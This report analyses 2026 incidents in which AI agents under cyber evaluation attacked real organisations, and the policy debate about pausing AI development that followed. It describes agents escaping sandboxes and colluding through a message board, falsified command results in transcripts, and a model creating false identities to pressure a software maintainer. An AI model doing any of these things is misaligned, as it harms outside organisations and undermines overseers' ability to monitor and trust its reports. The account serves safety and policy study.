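Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their work would be checked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They did not submit them, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have got full marks by submitting a calculated flag. By contrast, Fortune (2026) had described the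 agents in July as seeking the answers to their tasks, and OpenAI's August report still says that they looked for solutions online.

The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so the suspect ones could have been removed beforehand.

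The agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in anyway.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had anticipated this danger and designed its network controls partly to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic. In 2024, when a fault stopped a test target from starting, OpenAI's o1-preview model searched the network, found a misconfigured service and used it to get the flag. OpenAI described this in the safety documentation it published with the model. METR's May 2026 risk report, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

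OpenAI had also seen much of the behaviour itself. OpenAI's report gives the sequence:

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the package server during training | The report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Around this time, one team noticed some messages and forbidden internet access |
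| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Investigated an alert, found the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server, after taking administrator control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared password |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again within about a day | Had restarted cyber tests on 7 July |

When staff rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. OpenAI had the evidence but apparently had no rule for acting on it. If the company had decided in advance that any unauthorised internet contact would stop a test until someone explained it, the evaluation would have stopped at least two weeks before the attack.

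OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious network traffic even when it goes to plan, and staff can easily get used to the alarms. This is a good reason to write the stopping rule before the test starts.

OpenAI did not learn from its own monitoring that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, an alert about other activity led OpenAI's staff to some stolen Hugging Face credentials. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies compared their findings on 20 July.

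### How far OpenAI's explanation holds

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, but its own findings make this combination look less rare. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and their unauthorised messages became more serious. Some of this behaviour earned higher scores, so the training reinforced it. The notes in May also came from ordinary training tasks, one of which needed a missing protein file.

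OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In early experiments, models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for, and the monitor may still miss future incidents.

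Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these two claims. The company set the dates for the METR and Redwood investigation but agreed on the seven questions with the investigators. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed earlier. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies or how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the remedies would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

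The agents also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain falsified results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while its computer ran another. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both may be true, because a log can accurately record a false result. The investigators found only small, obvious trials but could not rule out subtler ones. Assessors who rely on transcripts should therefore compare them with network records that the model cannot reach.

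### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

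In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional company in the exercise, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

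Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The facts partly support this, since the models had false information and their task was to attack something. However, Opus 4.7 recognised at some point in all four of its runs that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, and warns against drawing firm conclusions about newer models from three separate incidents.

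Here models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse. Telling a model that nothing around it is real is therefore risky if the tester is wrong. Assessors usually worry about a different risk, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

The assumption that the test machines were offline was wrong. The instructions mentioned internet access, so someone had evidently thought about it, but neither company had checked whether the machines had it. An engineer could have checked in a minute by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. Reading a sample of transcripts would have been far less effective, because only about one run in 23,500 involved a break-in. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Waiting for complaints would not have worked, since the two organisations that Anthropic had reached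 by 30 July had noticed nothing.

Even the review of 141,006 runs missed a January case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 collected credentials from real systems, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later scan that covered far more than cyber tests. Anthropic reported that this scan identified the same four serious incidents and no others. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which will have access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

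### Several developers, one tester

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed that company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular had again worked on the test, and a setup error had again given the model internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's case, in which agents had to find a new flaw to get out.

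Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes. The Record says OpenAI has also reported a case involving Irregular. That case is presumably separate from the Hugging Face incident, since those agents escaped from OpenAI's own environment. Irregular has published what it called key findings but has not disclosed how many incidents there were.

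Much less is public about these cases than about the Hugging Face case. Neither Meta nor Google seems to have published anything comparable to OpenAI's report, so it is unclear whether anyone at either company had warned of the danger. The same one-minute connection test would probably have caught Meta's error, and Google's too if the cause was similar.

Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view, but when several developers hire the same tester, they may share its mistakes. If someone had noticed the January incident at Anthropic and warned Irregular's other clients, Google might have avoided its own in May. Airlines handle this problem by reporting near misses so that others can learn from them. A rule requiring assessment would send more work to a small number of qualified testers, so it should probably also require them to report such failures to every client within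 days.

### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the agents could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

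In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

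Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap may reflect a difference between the models, but the runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need to be told to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look unsolvable without going out of bounds, as with the impossible tasks at OpenAI. That mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

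The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's disclosure and after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. Pausing that week to review the setup would have prevented many of them, and perhaps all. Live monitoring would also have helped, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's general security system eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run, require a reason for any internet access, and check that tasks are solvable.

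### Predicting cyber ability from trends

AISI's mistake was to keep using an old judgement about risk while models were changing. A trend might show when such a judgement needs revising, and AISI tracks one for cyber tasks. It measures the length of the tasks models can complete by the time experts need for them, as METR's time horizon does. AISI first estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By May 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of both trends.

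If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In a year, that is about 2.8 with the older estimate and 5.9 with the newer one. Suppose a regulator requires stronger containment once models can complete four-hour tasks, and the best model currently manages one hour. Task length has to double twice, which would take 16 months at the older rate and a little over nine at the newer one. If the newer rate holds, a regulator who relied on the older one and planned to review the rule after a year would find that models had passed the threshold.

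Even nine months may be too long, because the newest models were also ahead of the faster trend. But those few models could reflect a single jump or a lasting acceleration, and it takes several more models to tell which. A regulator could use the faster trend to decide when to start preparing and measure each new model to decide when the rule applies, which would make the date matter much less.

A trend also helps only if someone acts on it. AISI published its faster estimate in May, but in July it was still relying on a risk judgement made for older models. A fixed trigger would be more reliable than memory. For example, a rule could require testers to reapprove internet access before the first test of every new model and whenever they give agents more time to work.

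The July incidents are later evidence of what models can do, though they don't yield a doubling time. They also suggest two gaps in any threshold based on task length. First, Wijk and colleagues think the agents at OpenAI together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so a score for one agent may understate what hundreds can do if they find a way to communicate. Second, the Claude models broke into companies with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, which much less capable models could use. No threshold for advanced cyber ability would have prevented those break-ins, so testers should check the network connection before every cyber test, however weak they think the model is.

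## When development or release has been delayed, and on what grounds

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By the end of November, it had paused training again and shelved a new model, and Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. European privacy regulators had been interrupting AI services since 2023, for quite different reasons.

| Case | Who decided | Stated ground | What it held up | Length | Condition for resuming |
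|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data, no age checks | Service to people in Italy | Four weeks | Privacy notices, a way to object, age checks |
| Google's Bard in the EU, June 2023 | Google, after the Irish authority objected | Authority had not seen an impact assessment | Release in the EU | One month | Information for the authority |
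| Meta in Europe, June 2024 | Meta, at the Irish authority's request | Doubts about the use of Facebook and Instagram posts | Training on Europeans' posts | 11 months | Clearer notices, an easier way to object |
| DeepSeek in Italy, January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | Inadequate answers about personal data | Processing of Italian users' data | No end date | Outcome of an investigation |
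| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | An agent evaded internet restrictions | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Open-ended | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Public release | Open-ended | A better balance of capability and unauthorised behaviour |
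| Anthropic's next model, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Security of the weights, alignment | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Other new Anthropic models, autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Misuse filters below standard | General release | Open-ended | Better filters |

The regulators mostly set conditions that an outsider could check, such as whether a website has a form for objecting, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly left themselves to decide whether to proceed.

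### Privacy orders in Europe

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the open letter calling for a pause, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. On 20 March, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response to the order.

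OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after explaining on its website how it used personal data, giving Europeans a form to object to that use, and adding an age check. The Garante did not require OpenAI to retrain the model or to show that ChatGPT disclosed fewer addresses, so the order did little about what the model had already memorised.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The fine took 21 months to impose, whereas the order interrupting the service took effect within a day or two. A regulator that wants to change a developer's behaviour quickly may achieve more by interrupting the service than by imposing a fine.

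The delay of Google's chatbot Bard in the EU is probably the closest existing case to assessing first and then continuing. Google planned to launch Bard there in June 2023, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in Europe, objected that it had not seen a data protection impact assessment. That was enough for Google to postpone the launch by about a month, although nobody had shown that Bard leaked anything.

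A year later the Irish commission asked Meta to postpone a plan to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Campaigners had complained in 11 countries that Meta should ask for people's consent instead of relying on its legitimate interests. Meta agreed on 14 June 2024 but called the delay a step backwards for European innovation. It began the training in May 2025, with clearer notices and a simpler form for objecting. The delay affected one source of data. Meta trained on others in the meantime, and released its largest Llama model up to then less than six weeks after agreeing to wait.

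The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, moved fastest against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot suddenly became popular in January 2025. It asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after asking, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order could not affect copies of DeepSeek's R1 model that people ran on their own computers, because DeepSeek had published the model's weights. Those copies send nothing to DeepSeek, which removes much of what worried the Garante, but they would still contain any address the model had memorised.

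No frontier developer seems to have slowed a training run because its own tests had found that a model leaked personal data. Meta came closest, but it was responding to a regulator. In October 2026, when Anthropic applied to go public, it disclosed that an early model had gained administrator access to another organisation's system during a cyber test and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It would presumably have done so even if the system had contained no personal data, because the main worry was that the model had got in.

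Developers may see little reason to delay training over privacy because they can often reduce leaks afterwards with a filter or new instructions. A leaked address also usually harms one person, whereas stolen weights or an escaped agent could put the company out of business.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

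On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI started that run, an agent in training reached the internet again. It got past a filter on web addresses and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected this pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, agrees with the Press Trust of India that a model had got around safeguards to reach the internet, so that was probably the immediate cause.

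In August OpenAI paused for a fixed period, which ended before the problem was resolved. In September it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition is better than a fixed period, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has met it, because it sets no measurable threshold. OpenAI could have required, for example, that outside testers spend 200 hours trying to reach the internet from its training machines and fail.

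News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Of all the cases in the table, this one most resembles a go/no-go assessment with a bad result, because OpenAI tested a particular model and decided not to release it based on what it found.

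Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If a rival keeps training during a pause, the more careful company falls behind and may be slower to stop the next time.

### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, primarily to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei explained on 30 November that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his explanation in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern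 about one had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) reported the same timetable on 3 December in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Weight security is a good reason to delay pretraining in particular. A thief can copy the weights even halfway through the run, so the developer needs protection in place before training starts. Alignment also depends partly on preparation, such as the improvements Anthropic is making to its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. The same reasoning would apply to removing personal data from the pretraining data, but privacy is not one of the two main grounds Amodei gives.

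Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own, and examining major changes to its algorithms before using them, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

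Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay, because the transfers are indefinite and take people from teams that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that postponing a training run while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. But a delay that hardly slows the field can still cause Anthropic to lose ground to competitors. Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, six weeks would use up almost half of that lead.

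#### Whether outsiders can check it

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its stock market filing of 26 October. Among its risks, it listed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV's account of the filing does not mention alignment. Anthropic may have added that reason later, or it may have given investors only the reason that concerned its assets.

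Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Going by the months alone, the announced move from November to January could be a delay of anywhere from about five to 13 weeks. The developer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

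A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. This is plausible because Anthropic had finished training at least two models between mid-July and early November. Another commenter replied that announcing a fake pause so publicly would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle. Anthropic could settle much of the question by letting METR, whose staff already work inside the company, confirm the original date and the day the run begins.

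Anthropic's share price doesn't show what the six-week delay cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But an important group of stock indexes was adding Anthropic at that day's close, as Tech Trenches notes, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. Other investors may have welcomed the caution, or thought the delay too short to matter.

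### Models held back from release, and the 14-day wait

Some reports confused the delay to pretraining with a separate decision about release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, begins by describing a pause in the release of the company's latest model, but also quotes Amodei, who distinguishes the two. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect requests for harmful help, were not good enough for more capable models. This pause has no fixed length. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

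The weak filters make this the clearest case of a developer delaying a release over hostile inputs. When a cleverly worded request for malicious code gets past a filter, a more capable model gives the attacker better code, so a filter that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's. None of the developers in the table cited tampering as a ground for delay, though better protection of the weights also makes tampering harder.

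Anthropic kept releasing other models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos for longer than it has now delayed pretraining. Amodei wrote in October that the hold lasted from February to June, and that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, but work on alignment and security can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Staff would therefore have two weeks to study the new model before using it to help build its successor.

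This may be too short. At OpenAI, agents began writing notes to one another in May, and staff first noticed any of the notes about two weeks later. The company took much longer to understand what was happening. Anthropic's case differs because it would be looking for trouble, but some behaviour appears only when thousands of agents run for days.

The exemption for safety work is sensible but difficult to police. Suppose an engineer asks the new model to speed up software that both the alignment team and the pretraining team use. Anthropic can call this safety work, even though it will also make the next model arrive sooner. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that he promises no check on the 14 days and no published log of the jobs that used the model. A log would take little effort to produce, because Anthropic presumably records which model each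 job uses.

### Rules that can require a delay

European data protection law gives regulators the most direct power to stop AI work, but only where it involves personal data. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can limit or ban an organisation's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Training counts as processing if the training data includes personal data, and the authority does not have to show that the finished model leaks it. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over the use of Europeans' posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using them.

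The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it has serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

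However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model in the EU, and the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before release. The Commission could therefore take a model that failed an assessment off the European market, but it probably could not make a company in California delay pretraining.

Developers can also commit themselves to pausing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change protects Anthropic against losing to a less careful rival. But no company in a close race has a significant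 lead, so the new version allows Anthropic to continue when competition is most likely to make it careless.

Anthropic postponed pretraining in November even though Amodei describes the leading companies as only a few months apart. The delay counts in its favour, but the company could decide differently next time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the stock market filing to mean that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will pace frontier development only if the whole industry does. According to his summary, Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to improve its own AI.

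California can fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which makes those promises partly enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the state that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that a developer can submit one document to satisfy the law while actually following another.

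President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who found a serious problem could warn the board, but the accord is voluntary and no court could enforce a delay under it.

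### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei wants Congress to go well beyond the accord. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he proposes risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory testing, and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a longer version of Anthropic's wait, lasting 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

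His last principle is to limit the pace of frontier AI development itself, and he suggests two ways to do it. The government could cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development, or it could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He prefers the second, Johnson reports, because it gives companies an incentive to make their technology safer. Under a cap, a company that had doubled its spending on safety would have to go as slowly as one that had spent nothing.

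To apply a threshold before training, a regulator would have to predict the model's capability from the planned computing power and the results of smaller models. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so a sensible rule would require the safeguards even when the predicted capability is somewhat below the threshold.

Amodei would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, and it would not protect companies from negligence lawsuits. thezvi agrees on both points.

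#### Critics who find it too weak

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models case by case is doomed because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Companies might then continue just as dangerously, but with official approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports both objections.

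Westover and Sheffield's argument is strong for hidden loyalties and for models that recognise tests, because a clean result proves little in those cases. It is much weaker for properties that assessors can measure fairly well, such as how often a model reproduces addresses from a known set of documents. A regulator could also refuse approval because no reliable test exists, but Amodei's outline does not specify who would bear the burden of proof.

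thezvi worries more about enforcement. He supports independent audits of risk reports, but cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company could not game. He suggests that embedded evaluators could help, since they would see more than the report.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. The only federal bill he has seen the company promote was a draft from October that would have allowed far less. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. After it leaked, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the language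 on state law.

The chatbot that gives out private addresses would never meet those conditions, even if it did so thousands of times a day. Amodei has since promised to make a stronger law one of his top priorities. As a check, Bullock has proposed writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

#### Critics who find it too strong

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei's essay was the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams would let today's leaders keep out newcomers.

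Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a firm like Argil would probably be exempt until it trained a model that rivalled the best. But a new company that got that far would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators, and wait as long, as Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion from investors. Lawmakers could reduce Anthropic's advantage by having the government pay for the tests. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, since a regulator with the power to stop one company's training could misuse it to help another. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals would limit this, much as such requirements limit other regulators.

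### OpenAI's proposal and the perplexity threshold

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to the passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

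They take up the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of defining thresholds partly by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

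Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, long before the model can carry out tasks, but companies would have to agree on how to measure it. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, but the second divides it into twice as many tokens. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, though neither predicts the passage better. Measuring per character avoids this. The test text also has to be absent from the training data, since a model that has memorised it will score too well. And two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do after post-training, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well.

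Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). He has reason to be suspicious, because a limit that rises with confidence may never stop anyone. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI gives no number, timetable or enforcement body. The second principle could still have some force if someone other than the developer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman ask for shared standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage, and OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity.

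### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compares AI development to a car racing towards a cliff and argues that slowing down is not enough.

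The pause would apply by default, as in the proposal to assess privacy, integrity and adversarial data first. Ending it would depend on Congress agreeing on rules rather than on a model's test results, so even a developer with excellent results would have to wait, possibly for years. The permanent ban would also need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply. AI already exceeds most people at some intellectual tasks and falls short at others, so the definition would have to specify which tasks count and on how many of them a model may outperform people.

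Amodei's objections to a pause apply here too, particularly his fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first. thezvi replies that the US has a larger lead over China than Amodei assumes, and that it has other ways to slow China down. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. A supporter of the bill could accept Amodei's fear about China and still favour a pause under an international agreement, but an American law cannot create such an agreement by itself.

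The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and unfinished bills expire with it, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control the House, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. Amodei's speed limit has no bill or sponsor yet, according to Tech Trenches. Congress will therefore almost certainly not have passed any of these proposals by the time Anthropic has to decide whether to begin pretraining in January.

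## The argument for slowing down, premise by premise

Since Congress will not have acted by January, each company will decide for itself whether to take its next step. The argument that it should wait for an assessment has six premises:

1. Continuing without an assessment risks serious harm.
2. An assessment can reveal or reduce that risk.
3. The assessment needs more time than the present pace of development allows.
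4. Developers and assessors would use the extra time for it.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the benefits postponed.
6. Other developers would not simply create the same risk in the meantime.

Some of the argument depends on evidence about whether assessments find problems, how long they take, what developers do with extra time, and how competitors react. It also depends on whether a harm is serious and whether avoiding it justifies delaying useful products, which are partly value judgements. Two people could agree about how often a chatbot gives out addresses and still disagree about whether the company should withdraw it.

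The premises also have to hold for the same step in AI development. If a model is dangerous only when the public can use it, that is a reason to delay its release, but not to delay training its successor.

### Whether continuing risks serious harm

Opponents of a pause often reply that the law can deal with harms as they arise. Technology Liberation Front's *on pausing ai* (2023) makes this argument, listing civil rights laws, consumer protection and the power to recall defective products among the tools governments already have.

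These tools work fairly well when victims know about the harm and someone can fix it. A woman who finds that a chatbot gives out her address can complain, and the company can stop the chatbot from sharing it. But nobody will sue over a hidden loyalty that nobody has noticed, and no agency can recall weights from thousands of private computers. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up, and adds that not acting is also a decision. But so is making a hasty rule, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better.

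Others accept that models may be dangerous but want to delay only their release. An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer argues that investment and research should continue, but that companies should test each model thoroughly before releasing it widely. It compares models to drugs, which must pass safety tests before patients can buy them.

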